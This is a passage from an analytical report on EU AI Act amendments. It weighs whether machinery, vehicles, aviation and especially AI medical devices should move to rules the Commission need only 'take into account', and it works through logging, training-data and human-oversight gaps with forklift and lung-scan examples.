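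Countries that apply a UN regulation generally have to accept each other's approvals under it. The Commission may later need a delegated act to add the regulation to the EU's list of vehicle rules, and the clause in the general vehicle approval law could apply at that point. But by then the text would be finished, and the Commission could only accept or reject it. An official who wanted lifetime logs would have to ask for them earlier, in Geneva, when the clauses on cars do not require anyone to do so.

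This route can also help people who want the logs, because if the EU persuaded the other countries to require them, the rule would cover many cars that the AI Act cannot.

### Machinery and the unions' objection

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a warehouse forklift with an AI emergency brake that fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system.

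Two authors from the European Trade Union Confederation fear a "watered-down version" of the AI Act's safeguards. They report that the Commission has started the process of adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but that nobody yet knows exactly how it will carry over each requirement. They want the Commission to publish a timetable with milestones and to finish well before August 2028.

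To be safe, the Commission would have to adopt the acts by the beginning of February 2028, ahead of the deadline, because the Parliament and the Council may have up to six months to object if the French text is correct. Manufacturers would then need time to change their designs, so a draft that appeared only in late 2027 would already be late for them.

In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, add that manufacturers must assess risks even where no such standard exists, and should follow the current state of science and technology to avoid liability. A forklift maker must therefore still assess the risks of the AI in its brake.

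The unions object that "standards cannot replace the law". They are right, because following a standard only creates a presumption that a product meets a legal requirement. If machinery law doesn't require a particular kind of log, a forklift maker that skips the logging chapter of an AI Act standard breaks no rule and gives up only a presumption it didn't need.

The standards are also late. Legislators cited the standards' "delayed preparation" as a reason for amending the AI Act in 2026. They now want the Commission to ask the private standards organisations for further standards that serve both the AI Act and the product laws. These would build on the AI Act standards, so they would be held up by any delay in those standards.

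However, Ståhl and Romani overstate the gap when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, the regulation as adopted in 2023 requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. This rule might cover the forklift, although a manufacturer could argue that an AI model that stops learning before sale does not evolve. The rule is also mainly meant to let authorities check compliance, so it would not necessarily give the driver or a safety representative access to the data.

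The move also removed less immediate protection than the article implies. The high-risk requirements did not yet bind machinery manufacturers when legislators moved machinery to Section B. The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to August 2028 for Section A products too. If the Commission meets its deadline, people who use machinery such as forklifts will wait no longer for protection than patients who use Section A products such as heart monitors with AI.

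The unions also fear that legislators will further narrow the definition of a safety component. Legislators wrote in 2026 that AI intended solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency has no safety function, so a manufacturer might market the forklift's brake as driver assistance. The present definition should still cover the brake, because its failure would endanger people. Under a narrower definition, the brake could drop out of the high-risk category. Articles 9 to 15 would then not protect the colleague behind the boxes, even if the Commission carried them over in full.

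According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that relax AI Act requirements for Section A products with equivalent rules of their own. This earlier task may show how strictly it compares the two sets of rules. If it accepts a vague duty to keep records as equivalent to Article 12, the unions will have good reason to worry about machinery.

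### Trains, ships and farm vehicles

Recital 27 is also the best available indication of progress for trains, ships' equipment and farm vehicles. It does not rule out preparatory work, but none of these sectors has a deadline. National authorities can therefore still approve a driverless tractor, for example, under rules that predate the duty. Of the three sectors, ships' equipment is the most likely to be where the duty is tested early, because the International Maritime Organization has been working on a code for autonomous ships and the marine clause covers the Commission's part in developing international standards.

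### Dropped, replaced or postponed?

Neither aviation nor machinery offers a clear example of a standard-setter considering a requirement and then dropping it. The closest is automatic logging in aircraft, which EASA could still settle in its second proposal. EASA's first proposal does not cover fully automated systems, but this is different from exempting them from the requirements.

Aviation has several good substitutes for the Act's requirements. Its hazard scale serves the purpose of Article 9 in a form that aircraft engineers already use, and its ban on learning in service addresses feedback loops more strictly than Article 15 does. The recording rules for automated vehicles and self-evolving machines are only partial substitutes, because each omits something Article 12 is meant to provide. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on which faults it would reveal, and the Commission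 would have to study that before relying on the substitute in court.

Most of the requirements have been postponed, and so far the delay is not unusual. The AI Act "will take full effect in 2028", according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), so aviation rules adopted in 2028 would arrive at about the same time as the binding requirements for Section A products. If trains and automated cars still had no corresponding rules in 2030, the effect on passengers and pedestrians would be much the same as if the Commission had rejected the requirements.

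Even a short delay can have lasting effects, because new technical rules often apply only to new designs. EASA's 2026 plan includes a separate project to update the crew alerting systems of already-certified large aeroplanes to the current standard, but only "to the maximum extent possible". If a manufacturer gets its cockpit cameras approved in 2027 without automatic logs, aircraft might fly with them for decades after the Commission makes logs compulsory.

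## Should AI medical devices come under the same clause?

Medical devices are still in Section A, so from August 2028 the high-risk requirements are due to bind the makers of AI heart monitors and of software that looks for tumours on scans. The Commission wants to move these devices to Section B, where the requirements would only have to be "taken into account" and would not bind makers directly. Germany's doctors object to that wording, while manufacturers argue that device law already protects patients.

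### The clause the Commission proposed

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed reforming the Medical Devices Regulation and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood. Most of the reform concerns costs and delays in approving devices of all kinds. One article would move both laws from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B.

The German Medical Association (2026) reproduces the key clauses in a position paper. A new Article 5(7) of the Medical Devices Regulation would let the Commission amend the general safety and performance requirements, for example to add requirements on "emerging risks or technologies". Under Article 5(8), the Commission "shall take into account" the high-risk requirements when it uses that power for AI devices. The same duty would apply when it adopts certain implementing acts or common specifications.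 Common specifications are technical rules that manufacturers must follow unless their own solution is at least as safe.

This clause is wider than the one for cars because it also covers AI that is itself the product. This matters in medicine, where a company may sell scan-reading software without any hardware. But the duty is no stronger, because the clause uses the same verb, which is the weakest of the options, and sets no level of protection. Unlike with machinery, the Commission could also choose never to add any AI requirements.

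Article 5(8) would apply only to high-risk AI, and a device's AI is high-risk only if the device needs third-party assessment. Few AI devices are currently exempt from that assessment. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the exceptions are a narrow category that manufacturers may certify themselves. However, the reform would also reduce the role of notified bodies for some devices. If it allowed the makers of a scan-reading program to certify it themselves, the program would no longer be high-risk, and the Commission could write rules for it without considering the AI Act.

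### Between the move and the first new rules

After the move, most of the AI Act would no longer apply to medical devices, as Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains. Until the Commission adopted AI rules under device law, a program that reads scans would have to meet only the general device requirements and other laws, such as those on data protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposes a similar plan in the Parliament, points out that such devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the duties that go with it.

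The effect on patients would depend on the dates. If the reform applied from January 2028 and the Commission adopted its first AI rules for devices in 2031, Articles 9 to 15 would never bind the manufacturers, and patients would go without those protections for about three years after August 2028. If the reform applied only from 2029, manufacturers would have to comply for some months and could then stop. A company that had already built automatic logs into its program might keep them, but a new competitor could leave them out.

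The German Medical Association warns of legal uncertainty and reduced patient safety during this period. The proposed clause would not limit how long the period lasted, so a member state suing the Commission for inaction would have no missed deadline to rely on, unlike Sweden in the biocides case.

### How the question came back

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the changes to the AI Act that became the July 2026 regulation. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the device makers' trade association, the Commission wanted the high-risk requirements to keep applying directly to medical devices, though later than planned. A month later, in the separate device reform, it instead proposed moving devices to Section B.

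The Parliament wanted to go further. In March 2026, Health Action International reported that two parliamentary committees had drafted amendments to delete Section A and move its products to Section B. Medical Device Network reports that the Parliament agreed by a large majority on 26 March to move both device laws to Section B. The national governments had adopted their position on 13 March, according to a later note by the Council of the European Union (2026). They wanted the AI Act's requirements to apply alongside device law.

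The governments largely prevailed in the deal of 7 May. The deal moved only machinery, a change MedTech Europe attributes to sustained pressure from Germany. The association said the same day that the device reform was now "the critical vehicle" for the concerns the deal had left unresolved.

A month later, several governments supported the Commission's plan for devices, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements. But governments also questioned several of the proposed powers to amend requirements by delegated act. If they deleted the power in Article 5(7), the Commission would lose its most direct way to put AI requirements into device law, and Article 5(8) would have less to apply to.

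The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its changes "largely retain the original proposal", according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In response, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned against exemptions from the AI Act. Health ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position on 8 December, as Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reports. In a statement issued that day, *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband criticised the governments for lowering AI safety requirements.

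These reactions suggest that the move to Section B, or something close to it, survived in both the committee and the Council. It is less certain whether either kept the words "take into account", since a text that largely retains the proposal could still contain a stronger verb. If the governments accepted the move, they gave up a position they had successfully defended in May. One reason may be that health ministers handle the device reform, and their main concern is keeping devices available.

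The full Parliament had yet to settle its position. The Council's June note gave early 2027 as the target for a vote, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) gave December as the expected date. After the vote, the Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text, so the wording of Article 5(8) can still change.

### The case for the move

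The Commission's main concern is that patients may lose access to devices if excessive requirements lead small firms to withdraw products or launch them late. In its memorandum on the proposal, the Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90 percent of them small or medium-sized. Only 51 notified bodies can assess devices under the Medical Devices Regulation, and only 19 under the diagnostics law. Legislators have repeatedly extended the transition to these laws because manufacturers and notified bodies were not ready.

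Delay can also harm patients. If a program finds lung tumours that doctors miss, every month of extra paperwork means some patients are diagnosed later. MedTech Europe (2026) says companies are already redirecting investment away from Europe.

The industry's second argument is duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already show that the software works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association believes a separate assessment of the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". It makes the same argument about glucose monitors, on the grounds that the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device. This is plausible because a wrong glucose reading may come from the sensor or the AI, and an assessor who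 examined only one could miss the fault.

BVMed, a German association of device makers, also wants any additional duties written into device law. MedTech Europe lobbied the Commission's president and national governments together with COCIR, whose members include makers of medical imaging equipment, and the technology association DIGITALEUROPE.

Guidance from MDCG (2025), a group of national device authorities chaired by the Commission, confirms that one notified body can assess a device under both laws together. The Commission can also relax AI requirements that device law already matches. Both points weaken the duplication argument. Manufacturers can reply that requirements will be relaxed only if the Commission acts, and that they would still have to follow two laws whose guidance and standards may change at different times. Following both would be hardest for very small firms, such as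 one with ten employees.

But this is an argument for putting all the requirements in one law, which legislators could do without making them optional. They did roughly this for machinery. During the original negotiations on the AI Act, COCIR itself proposed moving devices to Section B and applying only those AI requirements that "close gaps in medical device legislation". That proposal assumed someone would identify and fill the gaps.

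The Commission has done little of that work publicly. According to the Council's June note, the Commission saw no need for an impact assessment of the reform because the key features of existing law would remain unchanged. It did evaluate the device laws and estimate the savings. For AI devices, however, the move would replace binding requirements with a duty on the Commission to consider those requirements, even if the key features of device law may well stay the same.

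### The case against it

The German Medical Association supports the reform's general aims but objects to the AI clause. It would prefer to leave devices in Section A. If legislators move them anyway, it wants the high-risk requirements written into device law.

It considers the formula too weak because "its current wording allows for a weakening of requirements". It proposes that the Commission "include" the requirements in its rules, "so that the same level of patient safety is ensured". This would turn Article 5(8) from a duty of process into a duty of result. The court rulings on similar wording generally support the doctors' reading.

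The doctors also point out that transferring all of Articles 9 to 15 would still leave a gap. Article 26 of the AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, such as hospitals. They must assign people to oversee the system, control the data they feed into it, monitor how it works and report incidents. Device law has no concept of a deployer. Article 5(8) does not mention Article 26, and the machinery clause does not cover it. The doctors' demand is more credible because hospitals and doctors' practices would have to carry out these duties themselves.

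The doctors' view that human oversight is too significant to leave to delegated acts is harder to assess. If human oversight is an essential part of the law, only legislators can regulate it, and a manufacturer could challenge a delegated act that introduced it. But legislators could settle the principle in one sentence of the regulation and leave the technical detail to the Commission. The doctors' alternative wording partly does this by naming human oversight in Article 5(8).

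Consumer groups, pharmacists, hospitals and other doctors' organisations also oppose the move. They call it an "unacceptable rollback" in a joint letter of July 2026, published by the European doctors' federation CPME (2026). In the version published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026), they ask legislators to keep both device laws in Section A.

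The TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest because its members earn money from testing products, but it has not opposed every reduction in testing. It welcomed parts of the reform and suggested lighter checks and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, which would not lower the requirements for all manufacturers.

### An AI tool that reads lung scans

Device law treats diagnostic software as a medical device. This includes a program sold to mark possible tumours on lung scans, which needs a notified body's approval. The table compares the current Medical Devices Regulation with the high-risk requirements.

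| Article of the AI Act | What device law already requires | What would depend on the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A risk management system for the device's whole life | Attention to risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| 10, data | Clinical evidence that the program works for its intended patients | Checks of the training data for errors, gaps and bias |
| 11, documentation | A technical file on design, testing and risks | Details specific to AI, such as where the training data came from |
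| 12, record-keeping | Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, but no general duty to log automatically | Automatic logs of the program's operation |
| 13, transparency | Instructions on purpose, performance and remaining risks | Information that helps doctors to interpret the AI's output |
| 14, human oversight | A design that reduces errors by users | Means for doctors to override or stop the AI, and safeguards against relying on it too much |
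| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliable performance and protection against unauthorised access | Protection against feedback loops and manipulated training data |

The manufacturers are largely right about Articles 9 and 11, where a second set of documents would add little. Much of Articles 13 and 15 also overlaps with device law. Device law is more demanding than the AI Act in one respect. It requires the company to produce clinical evidence, which matters because a program could meet every technical requirement and still fail to help patients.

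Clinical evidence cannot fully replace the checks on data. Suppose the company tests the program on 1,000 people with lung cancer, 50 of whom also have scars from tuberculosis. It finds 893 of the 950 tumours in patients without scars but only 27 of the 50 in patients with them. The overall detection rate is 92 percent, even though the program misses almost half the tumours in the smaller group. A careful notified body might ask for separate results. But Article 10 would require the company to look for gaps in its training data whether or not anyone asked, and it might find before the trial that it had hardly any scans of scarred lungs.

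Logs help explain errors that are discovered later. If a doctor finds a tumour that was already visible on last year's scan, the hospital will want to know whether the program failed to mark it or someone dismissed the mark. The hospital probably still has the scan, but the company may have updated the program several times since. A log of the program's version and output would show which happened. The Commission would find it harder to reject logs on privacy grounds here than for automated cars, because hospitals already keep patients' scans and medical records.

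Human oversight is the most important of the missing requirements if the program does more than assist a radiologist. If a radiologist examines every scan, they can ignore a wrong mark. But a hospital might use the program to set aside scans that look normal, so that no doctor sees them. A missed tumour would go unnoticed, and a right to override the AI wouldn't help because nobody would know when to use it. The company would have to design the program to allow checks, such as by sending a sample of the "normal" scans to a radiologist, and the hospital would have to provide someone to examine them. The hospital's part is a deployer's duty, which Article 5(8) leaves out.

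The comparison does not support MedTech Europe's claim that assessing the AI would add no meaningful safety check. It also does not show that devices must stay in Section A. Legislators could put rules on training data, logs and oversight into device law and spare manufacturers the duplicate documents.

### Moving devices only when the rules are ready

As a further fallback, the German Medical Association wants any move of devices to Section B to take effect only after the new AI rules for devices and their use are in force. Until then, the AI Act would continue to apply to devices as it does now.

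The doctors' plan would protect patients from delay better than the machinery clause, which leaves a gap if the Commission is late. If the Commission were late, the makers of lung-scan software would still be subject to the AI Act. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to press for new rules, whereas under the Commission's proposal they would lose nothing if the rules never came.

Timing alone would not prevent dilution, because the Commission could trigger the move by adopting a brief, undemanding act. The doctors' plan therefore also needs their stronger verb, or at least a minimum level of protection that the new rules must meet.
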